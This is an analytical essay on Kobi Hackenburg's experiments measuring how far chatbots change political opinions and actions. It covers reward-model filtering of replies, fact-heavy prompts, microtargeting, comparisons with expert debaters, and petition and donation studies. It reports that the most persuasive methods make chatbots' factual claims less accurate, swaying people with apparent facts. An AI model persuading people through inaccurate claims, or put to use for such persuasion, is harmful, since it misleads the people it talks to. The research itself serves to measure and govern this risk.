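# Kobi Hackenburg's assessment of the risks of persuasive conversational AI

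## Who Kobi Hackenburg is and what the assessment says

Kobi Hackenburg is a computational social scientist who studies how far chatbots can change what people think and do. In 2026, Falling Walls interviewed them as a finalist in an international science competition. The interview, *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, describes them as completing a PhD at the University of Oxford, leading the research on AI persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), and holding a visiting fellowship at the London School of Economics. They came to the subject more from politics than from computing. An older profile from the Oxford Internet Institute lists a first degree in political science, master's degrees in political communication and in social data science, and a part-time job on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute.

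Hackenburg says the research aims to establish "influence over humans as a measurable, governable property of AI systems". Persuasion effects are usually small, so measuring differences in persuasiveness between AI systems takes far more participants than a normal psychology experiment recruits. Finding out why a system persuades can also require training and modifying it, which few social scientists know how to do. The experiments had involved more than 100,000 people by March 2026, when Hackenburg (2026) presented the programme at Cambridge in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*.

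Five papers carry most of the argument:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 writes more persuasive political messages when it has data about the reader.
- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compared short messages from 24 AI systems of very different sizes.
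- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, turned from messages to conversations, with 76,977 people, 19 AI systems and 707 political issues. *Science* published this "levers study" in December 2025.
- Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked whether a conversation with AI gets people to sign real petitions and give money (the petition study, April 2026).
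- Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against laypeople, professional canvassers and championship debaters (the expert study, which came out in June 2026 and which the team revised that November).

Hackenburg did all of this work with others. His collaborators include Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who studies society and the internet, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, and Christopher Summerfield, who works at both Oxford and the AI Security Institute. The British government funded the levers study and the expert study.

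### How a model learns, and how researchers measure persuasion

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is the AI system behind a chatbot, and it has learned from text to produce text. Its developers train it in two stages. The first is a long general training on enormous amounts of text. The amount of computation used in this stage is the model's *scale*, although the 2025 paper on single messages used a related measure, the number of adjustable values inside the model.

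The next stage is *post-training*, which is any further training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers usually use it to make the model a helpful conversational partner, but they can also use it to make the model more persuasive. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in two ways. They trained models to imitate earlier conversations that had been especially persuasive. They also built a *reward model*, a second model that scores candidate replies by how much each is likely to change the listener's mind, so that the chatbot can send the highest-scoring one.

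*Prompting* means giving the chatbot written instructions without training it. These can be as short as "Be as persuasive as you can" or can prescribe a method, such as telling stories or arguing with facts. *Microtargeting*, or personalization, means fitting the argument to data about the person, such as their age, party and existing opinions. Whoever runs the chatbot can put that data in the prompt or use it in training.

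In the experiments on opinion, people rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a group that receives the persuasion or a control group that doesn't. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 48. After talking with the chatbot, the first group averages 58. The control group, which talked about something else, averages 50. The first group rose by 10 points, but the persuasive effect is 8, because the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion. People's answers change when someone asks them the same question twice, and without a control group that change would be counted as persuasion. As a real example of such an effect, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one short message from a model of average size moved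 readers by 5.77 points.

An average effect of eight points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 80 points and the rest didn't move. In a press release claim that some technique raised persuasiveness "by up to 51%", the percentage is the increase in the effect, not the share of people persuaded. Going from 8 points to 12, for example, is a 50% increase but only 4 more points on the scale. In the petition study, however, a "point" is one extra signature per hundred people.

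### Alarm and dismissal

Hackenburg told Falling Walls that the public debate was "polarised between alarm and dismissal", and that the research had helped to calibrate it. There are serious arguments both for alarm and for dismissing the risks.

The case for alarm rests largely on the use of personal data. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertising in the 2016 US presidential election, and, as Hackenburg and Margetts recount, the press has since written extensively about data-driven campaigns that sway elections. Campaign staff can write only so many versions of an ad, whereas a language model could write one for each voter. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) describe how software could infer someone's personality from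 the text they read, and a model could then write a political ad to suit it. They warn that combining these steps could create a "manipulation machine" that targets each person's vulnerabilities without a human operator.

The rest of the fear comes from the growth of the models themselves. Models have improved at many tasks as developers put more computation into them. If persuasion improves the same way, each generation will be better at changing minds than the last, and whoever controls the largest models will have the most persuasive ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in an October 2023 post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes that post alongside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicts that super-persuasive machines will overpower many people,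 perhaps including himself. The worry extends beyond technology executives. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a poll in which majorities in all 29 countries surveyed worried about AI being used to manipulate public opinion, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who ranked large-scale manipulation among the most concerning and plausible risks.

People who dismiss the danger start from what political scientists knew before chatbots arrived. Campaigns spend fortunes on advertising and get little for it. The expert study cites an analysis of 59 randomized experiments in which political ads had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. One explanation, from theories of politically motivated reasoning, is that people judge evidence partly by whether it suits their side. If so, a stream of facts from a machine should fail to persuade the voters it most needs to reach. In Scientific American's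 *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a Cornell professor and co-author of the levers study, described the conventional view that it is exceedingly difficult to change people's minds about politics. Skeptics also doubt microtargeting. It can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and a body of research suggests that a good political message moves most groups by roughly the same amount.

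The sceptics' case has shifted as experiments have accumulated. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, grants that models persuade people and doubts only how easily that ability turns into influence over real events. Tadepalli, whose subtitle is "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", goes further and thinks the ability has not turned into such influence so far. This is a better objection than the claim that people never change their minds, and much harder to rebut with a laboratory experiment.

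### Hackenburg's position

Hackenburg states his own view most plainly in the Falling Walls interview and in the press release for the levers study, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025). His view can be summarized in six claims.

1. AI persuasion is real, and it can exceed that of skilled human persuaders.
2. It works through "informational density rather than psychological manipulation". The chatbot packs a conversation with factual claims faster than any person can.
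3. Model size and microtargeting matter less than people fear. Post-training and prompting matter more.
4. The methods that make models more persuasive also tend to make what they say less accurate (the accuracy trade-off).
5. The ability to persuade is "not intrinsically harmful". Talking with AI can, for example, teach people about politics as effectively as searching the internet.
6. Influence over people should become a standard part of how governments and developers evaluate AI systems, before release and after it.

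The first claim is aimed at people who dismiss the risk and the third at people alarmed by it, but the third is less reassuring than it seems. If persuasiveness came mainly from model size, a few rich companies would control it, and regulators would know whom to watch. But Hackenburg says in the press release that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as the giant commercial ones. Someone who worried about Cambridge Analytica could fairly conclude that more people can now run such an operation.

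The second and fourth claims are also in some tension. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Arguing with facts sounds like persuasion in this sense, but if a fair share of the "facts" are wrong and the listener can't tell, it comes closer to manipulation, even if the chatbot never plays on anybody's fears. Adina Roskies, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who was not involved in the research, made a similar point to Scientific American: people "are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

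Some of Hackenburg's claims in the interview are also stronger than those in the papers. Hackenburg says the contest with human experts had outcomes "measured in real behaviour rather than stated opinion". That is true of one of the four experiments in the expert study, in which participants could give away some or all of a £1 bonus. In the other three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, which is stated opinion. Hackenburg also says that size was not what made models persuasive, but the levers study found that larger models are somewhat more persuasive when their post-training is the same. Where the interview and the papers differ, the papers are the better guide to what Hackenburg and their colleagues can support.

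### From limits to "superhuman persuasion"

Hackenburg's emphasis has shifted a long way in two and a half years, and the early papers were mostly about the limits of AI persuasion. In June 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from microtargeting and judged that personalization with the models of the time was unlikely to cause "a dramatic rise in the persuasiveness of static political messages". They cautioned that their result might be a lower bound. When two critics warned against reading it as proof that AI can't personalize persuasion, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said they expected later experiments to find some benefit. The March 2025 paper on model size concluded that single messages might soon reach "an effective ceiling" on what larger models could add.

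Both of those papers studied texts that people read once, while the levers study examined conversation. The tone also changed, with Hackenburg now speaking of "the remarkable persuasive power of conversational AI systems". The paper forecasts that if the volume of information is what persuades people, AI could overtake even elite human persuaders, because no human can produce so much information so quickly. Three months later, the Cambridge talk had "superhuman persuasion" in its title and previewed the contest with champion debaters.

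None of this means Hackenburg changed his mind. A ten-minute conversation can include dozens of facts, while a 200-word message can include only a few, so a low limit on how persuasive messages can be is compatible with a much higher limit for chatbots. The models had also improved in the meantime, and they were compared with different humans. In the 2025 paper, no model significantly outperformed a set of messages written by human researchers. By 2026, the comparison was with people who argue professionally or in competitions, typing live.

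Not every later paper has raised the estimate of the danger. In April 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the petition study that the approaches best at changing opinions were not the ones best at getting people to act, and warned that research on attitudes, including their own, may "generalize poorly to behaviour". The November 2026 revision of the expert study treats it as settled that AI can out-persuade humans, at least in text conversation, and says the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use that ability. It also gives reasons the impact could be smaller than the experiments suggest. Platforms may keep persuasive bots away from the people they target, people may learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as a machine's, and few voters will spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot without being paid.

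## Why training and instructions matter more than model size or personal data

Hackenburg's first two studies used short written messages to test the things people feared most, personal data and ever larger models. For the microtargeting study, Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that inserted participants' answers about their demographics and politics directly into GPT-4's prompt, so that the model wrote a new message for each reader. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree, whose message would be very different from one written for a 61-year-old religious conservative man who only finished high school. The experiment had 8,587 participants and covered four political issues. GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but the tailored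 ones were no more persuasive than the generic ones.

The sceptics of microtargeting may be right that most people respond to the same arguments, or GPT-4 may have been bad at guessing what would appeal to whom. In comments the University of Oxford (2024) published with the paper, the researchers noted that even the best models of the time couldn't always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups, which accurate targeting seems to require. If that was the problem, better models might solve it.

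The study of model size first appeared as a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues, and tested them on 25,982 US adults. Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gain followed a logarithm:

effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ 37.9 billion)

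A model's size is its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), and the average in the sample is 37.9 billion. Each doubling in size adds about 0.9 points, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters helps as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, which costs far more. In direct comparisons, a model with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, one of the two most advanced models in the test.

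To find the reason, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for length, readability, moral language and emotional language, but none of these reliably predicted persuasion. The reliable predictor was whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this, larger models no longer had a statistically significant advantage. The largest models already had perfect scores on this measure, so on this account, making them larger would not make them more persuasive. However, the team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and short messages give a capable model little room to use other skills.

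### The levers study

For the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participant counts for the three experiments add up to 76,977, but some people took part in more than one, so the study included 42,357 different people.

Each participant got a random political issue, explained their view of it in a text box, and gave the usual ratings before and after the conversation. They had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, even though participants would have been paid the same for leaving after two turns.

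The first experiment compared 13 models of very different sizes. It also included a second conversation, always with GPT-4o, and these second conversations supplied most of the training data. The second experiment tested whether that training made models more persuasive. The third focused on large commercial models, including two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved them by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is closer to 48% of 6.1. Either way, conversation was roughly 50% more persuasive than a message, and part of the effect remained a month later.

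### What a larger model buys

To isolate the effect of size, the team took openly available models and gave them all the same training in ordinary conversation. In this group, ten times more computation in the general training went with 1.83 more points of persuasion. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the figure was 1.59, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Extending that line beyond the largest models of the time gives the central comparison of the paper:

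| Change | Expected or observed gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation | +1.59 points (predicted) |
| A hundred times more computation | +3.19 points (predicted) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points (observed) |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. If so, OpenAI gained more persuasiveness by changing the post-training than it could expect to gain by making the model a hundred times larger.

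This striking comparison depends heavily on one pair of models. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-4o or what it changed between versions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that post-training was the only difference, or say which part of it mattered. The 3.50-point gap also pools versions with and without the team's own additions. Between the two versions as OpenAI released them, the gap was 3.15 points, almost exactly the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase. Given the interval on the size estimate, a hundredfold increase could be worth about 2.1 to 4.3 points. The evidence therefore supports "as much as a hundredfold increase" better than "more than a hundredfold increase".

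Model size still matters. The smallest model in the first experiment, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.24 points, while the largest openly available one, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.70. No instruction or training method in the study made that much difference. Hackenburg's claim is about making already large models larger, and the results for commercial models support it. Among those models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with only 0.32 points more persuasion, with an interval that included zero. xAI's Grok-3 was probably the largest model in the study, but it moved people by 9.05 points, well below the 11.76 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

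### How the reward model chooses replies

The team could examine its own training methods much more closely than OpenAI's. The more successful one used a reward model, and it worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations from the first experiment, along with how much each participant's opinion had changed.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict that change from the conversation so far.
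3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies each time the person wrote something.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.
5. When the person answered, the process started again.

This does not change the chatbot, which still writes the same kinds of replies, but the weaker ones are removed before the user sees them. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as post-training, though it could equally be called a filter on the model's output.

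The method worked best on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that anyone can download. Its persuasive effect rose from 5.93 points to 8.97, which is the headline increase of 51%. With the reward model, this small model was more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama without one (7.64 points), which had used about fifty times as much computation. It also matched the older GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment.

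This result is the basis for Hackenburg's warning about small, widely available models, which could also let people avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. The warning may well be right, but this experiment doesn't quite demonstrate it. The small model matched GPT-4o while a reward model picked its replies, and that reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's paid service. To avoid commercial companies altogether, someone would need a reward model built on an open system, and tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion to train it.

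Other gains were smaller than 51%, at 28% for the large Llama model and an average of about 6% for commercial models (0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies are so consistent that the best draft differs little from the rest. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because all the drafts in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, leaving it no choice between strategies.

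In the other method, imitation, the team trained the Llama models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. The gain in persuasion was 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A conversation can change someone's opinion a lot because that person was easy to persuade, and training a model to copy the chatbot's replies won't reproduce that.

The claim that post-training matters more than size draws on a large gain for small open models, a small gain for commercial models, no gain from imitation, and one large jump in GPT-4o that nobody outside OpenAI can explain. It is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but for the most advanced models it depends mostly on the GPT-4o jump.

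### Instructions and personal data

Prompting is far simpler. In every experiment, the researchers randomly gave the chatbot either a basic request to be persuasive or one of seven longer prompts that drew on research into human persuasion. The table shows how much each method added to the basic prompt's persuasive effect, and how many fact-checkable claims the chatbot made per conversation in the third experiment.

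| Instruction | Gain, all experiments | Gain, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Use any mix of the methods | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
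| Draw out the listener's views, then argue | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Measured against the control group, the facts-and-evidence prompt (the "information prompt") moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt. Methods that rely on empathy or shared values did worse than the basic prompt, which specified no method. Hackenburg and colleagues do not conclude that these methods fail in general. People may feel goodwill toward a person who listens patiently but not toward software that does the same.

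The team took personalization further than Hackenburg and Margetts had. They put people's initial opinions and explanations into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the reward model the same data when it scored replies. The last two methods used nine further facts about each person, including age, education, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and each method added less than 1 point.

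The sample was large enough to show that the benefit is real, which the 2024 experiment couldn't do, but the benefit is still small. One reason may be that a conversation is already partly personal. People tell the chatbot what they think and what bothers them about its arguments, and it can respond to that without a data file. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the file adds to what people reveal anyway. The file also contained only answers to a short questionnaire, with no browsing history, private messages or record of earlier conversations.

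### Is information really the mechanism?

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the number of factual claims in a conversation, which they call its *information density*, connects most of these results and drives much of AI's persuasive power. The prompts that produced the most factual claims were usually the most persuasive, and where the reward model worked well, it also increased the number of claims. GPT-4o counted most of the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

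Across the eight prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77 (0.76 in the July 2025 preprint), where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. With so few prompts, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be almost perfect or almost absent. The estimated slope is more precise, at 0.30 points of persuasion per additional claim, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. In a separate analysis of every condition in the study, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among commercial models.

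These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and telling a chatbot to give evidence may also make it sound more confident or stick more closely to the argument. As a check, they asked participants whether they felt they had learned a lot, and the answers followed the same pattern. But people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned a lot. The later expert study tested this more directly by including a slowed-down AI.

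Some results from the third experiment also don't fit the pattern that more claims make a conversation more persuasive. The prompt to show that other people agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Differences between models fit the pattern even less well. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made about 22 and moved them by 15.5. At 0.30 points per claim, Grok-3 should have been ahead by almost 4 points, but it was behind by 3.7. Its claims were also much less accurate, which may or may not be the reason. Information density seems to explain why a given model is more persuasive with one prompt than another, but it doesn't reliably predict which model is most persuasive.

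Results from newer models also cast doubt on the advantage of the information prompt. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave exactly the same information prompt to four models in August 2025, in an experiment with 12,988 people on immigration and the minimum wage. On immigration, 19.6 more people per hundred supported the chatbot's side than in a control group when the models had the information prompt, and 21.0 more when they had a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. The information prompt made a slight, uncertain improvement for three of the models, but for GPT-4.1 it reduced the effect from 17.1 to 12.7.

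This result covers two issues, compared with 707 in the levers study, so it doesn't overturn that study, but it suggests that the 27% gain is specific to particular models rather than true of AI in general. Newer models may already argue with facts without being told to, so the prompt has less to add. That would fit the information account, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 got worse.

### Two studies that point in different directions

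The closest independent test of these ideas was run before the levers study began. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

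Argyle and colleagues' result on tailoring agrees with Hackenburg's. Their experiments could detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so an advantage of 0.43 would have been too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues say their own result on conversation "contrasts sharply" with Argyle and colleagues', but the contrast may be less sharp than that. If conversation increases a 3-point effect by half, the difference is 1.5 points, which is about the smallest that Argyle and colleagues could detect. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most.

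The motivational interview was often the weakest of the four approaches, and it was the only one in which GPT-4 offered no information or arguments of its own. This result, from a different team, country and model, fits the poor performance of the listening prompt in the levers study. It is probably the best outside support for the idea that conversational AI persuades through the content of what it says.

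The main evidence for a larger effect from personal data comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that describes an earlier version of the work, reports that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive when it had minimal personal information about the person it was debating. If so little data can make GPT-4 more persuasive, 0.43 points looks like an underestimate.

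But both of those results compare GPT-4 with people. Measuring the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, as the levers study did on a very large scale. One version can beat humans by a statistically significant margin while the other falls just short of significance, even when the two versions barely differ. Tailoring may also help more in a debate against an opponent than in a chat about policy, so both findings could be right.

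Hackenburg's low estimate is therefore the better supported one for ordinary political data in a single conversation. It applies much less clearly to an assistant that someone has confided in for a year. Such an assistant would have far more information than nine survey answers and many chances to use it, and none of these experiments gave a model either advantage.

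## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to elections

Nearly all the results so far are changes on an opinion scale, measured minutes after a conversation that researchers paid people to have. To sway an election, a chatbot also has to outperform the methods campaigns already use, change what people do as well as what they think, and have an effect that lasts until they vote. It also has to get voters to talk to it, which is what Hackenburg's critics doubt most.

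### The contest with expert humans

The expert study ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and tested persuasion on 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, which measured opinions in the usual way, each person spent about 14 minutes discussing one of ten British policy positions by text with a partner. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or a machine. The machines were leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue using facts.

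Hackenburg and colleagues went to some trouble to find good human opponents and give them time to prepare:

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
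| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten topics themselves and earned about £8.50 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI. The top performer could also win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations of this kind in their careers.

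AI was more persuasive than every human group, moving people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for the random laypeople. The team also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none was more persuasive than the AI average.

Coaching didn't help much. The returning debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They gained about 1 point, which could be chance. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment they had been 6.0 points behind, so the gap shrank from 6.0 to 4.1.)

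The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI wait an average of 92 seconds before each reply and held its messages to about the debaters' length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The slowed AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated it much lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and only somewhat lower for making them feel understood. Both results fit the information account. But a short, slow message has less room for everything, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the rest of what the AI writes.

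AI's advantage over human persuaders depends on long, instant replies. If a campaign uses a channel where people expect two sentences at a time, AI may be no better than a very good human. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and campaigns can't hire thousands of debating champions.

The June version of the paper was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and the November revision narrowed the claim to "text-based dialogue". The narrower claim is sensible because debating and canvassing are mostly spoken, while the experts in the study had to type to strangers, in strict turns, without pasting in prepared material. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed the experts down, and that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts.

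### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The revision also changed the description of this result from "nearly 3x" to "more than 3x" as effective. The second phrase fits the figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The difference of 14.7 points is much more certain. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict real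 donations well. That seems right, and the paper itself calls the behaviour "low-stakes".

The petition study measured an action closer to politics. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, people talked with an AI for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who completed the signing process, which meant going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organization. The persuasive conversation produced 12.8 more signatures per hundred people than a chat about a neutral topic in the first experiment, and 19.7 more in the second.

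So AI can get people to act, at least when the action takes only a minute and requires an email address. The study bases its warning that research on attitudes may not carry over to behaviour on a comparison of methods of persuasion. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second's eight persuasion strategies, with neither distinguishable from zero.

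Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 signatures per hundred people. Helping people plan exactly how they would act added 21.2, asking for small commitments before larger ones added 20.6, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

These correlations compare a small number of methods, and the eight strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that a real relationship would be hard to see. They therefore don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated in any one person. But they do limit what a campaign or regulator can learn from the levers study. It ranks prompts, training methods and models by their effect on opinion, and nothing in the petition study suggests that the same ranking would hold for getting people to vote.

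One explanation is that the two kinds of effect occur in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support a petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Political scientists have long distinguished persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters, which is what a campaign needs to do to raise turnout on its own side. Experiments that measure only opinions would largely miss this mobilization.

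### Voters and candidates

Lin and colleagues studied something closer to voting than signing a petition in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which *Nature* published in December 2025. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they had more than 2,000 people chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

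The effects were larger, about 10 points, when the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. But Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the bots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who led the 2024 experiments on immigration and schools, told the magazine that a bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own candidate.

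This suggests some caution about applying the levers study to elections. Its participants moved by around 10 points on policy questions that many had probably never thought about, while Americans moved by only two to four points on Trump, whom they had been thinking about for nearly a decade. A chatbot would presumably be most persuasive where voters don't know the candidates or the issue well, such as in a local election or a referendum on a technical subject.

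### How long the effect lasts

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the expert study, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

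Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. The team had preregistered its analysis plan (published it in advance) for the main experiments but not for this second follow-up. That leaves more room for choices that could affect the result, although the analysis used the same preregistered statistical models as before.

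Other forms of persuasion fade too. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Five weeks later, both had kept a little over half of their effect, so AI persuasion doesn't look unusually durable or fragile. A single conversation in the last weeks of a campaign could still matter on polling day, but one from the previous winter would have mostly worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

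### Will anyone talk to it?

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that the difficulty is getting someone's attention. An ad plays whether or not the viewer wants it to, while a chatbot needs the voter to reply several times about a subject that many people avoid even with their families.

The most frequently quoted figure on people's willingness to talk politics with an AI comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. A news feature in *Science* in August 2026 reportedly described it as 73 out of 8,000 people being willing to do so. In the paper, 8,253 people saw an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered them $1 to chat with a bot. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message and 73, or under 1%, wrote two or more. Almost everyone else scrolled past the ad, as people do with nearly all ads, and many may not have noticed it, so the figure doesn't show how many would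 refuse to talk politics with an AI.

The low response still matters, because the effect of a campaign depends on both steps:

votes gained ≈ people shown the ad × share who have a conversation × share of those persuaded

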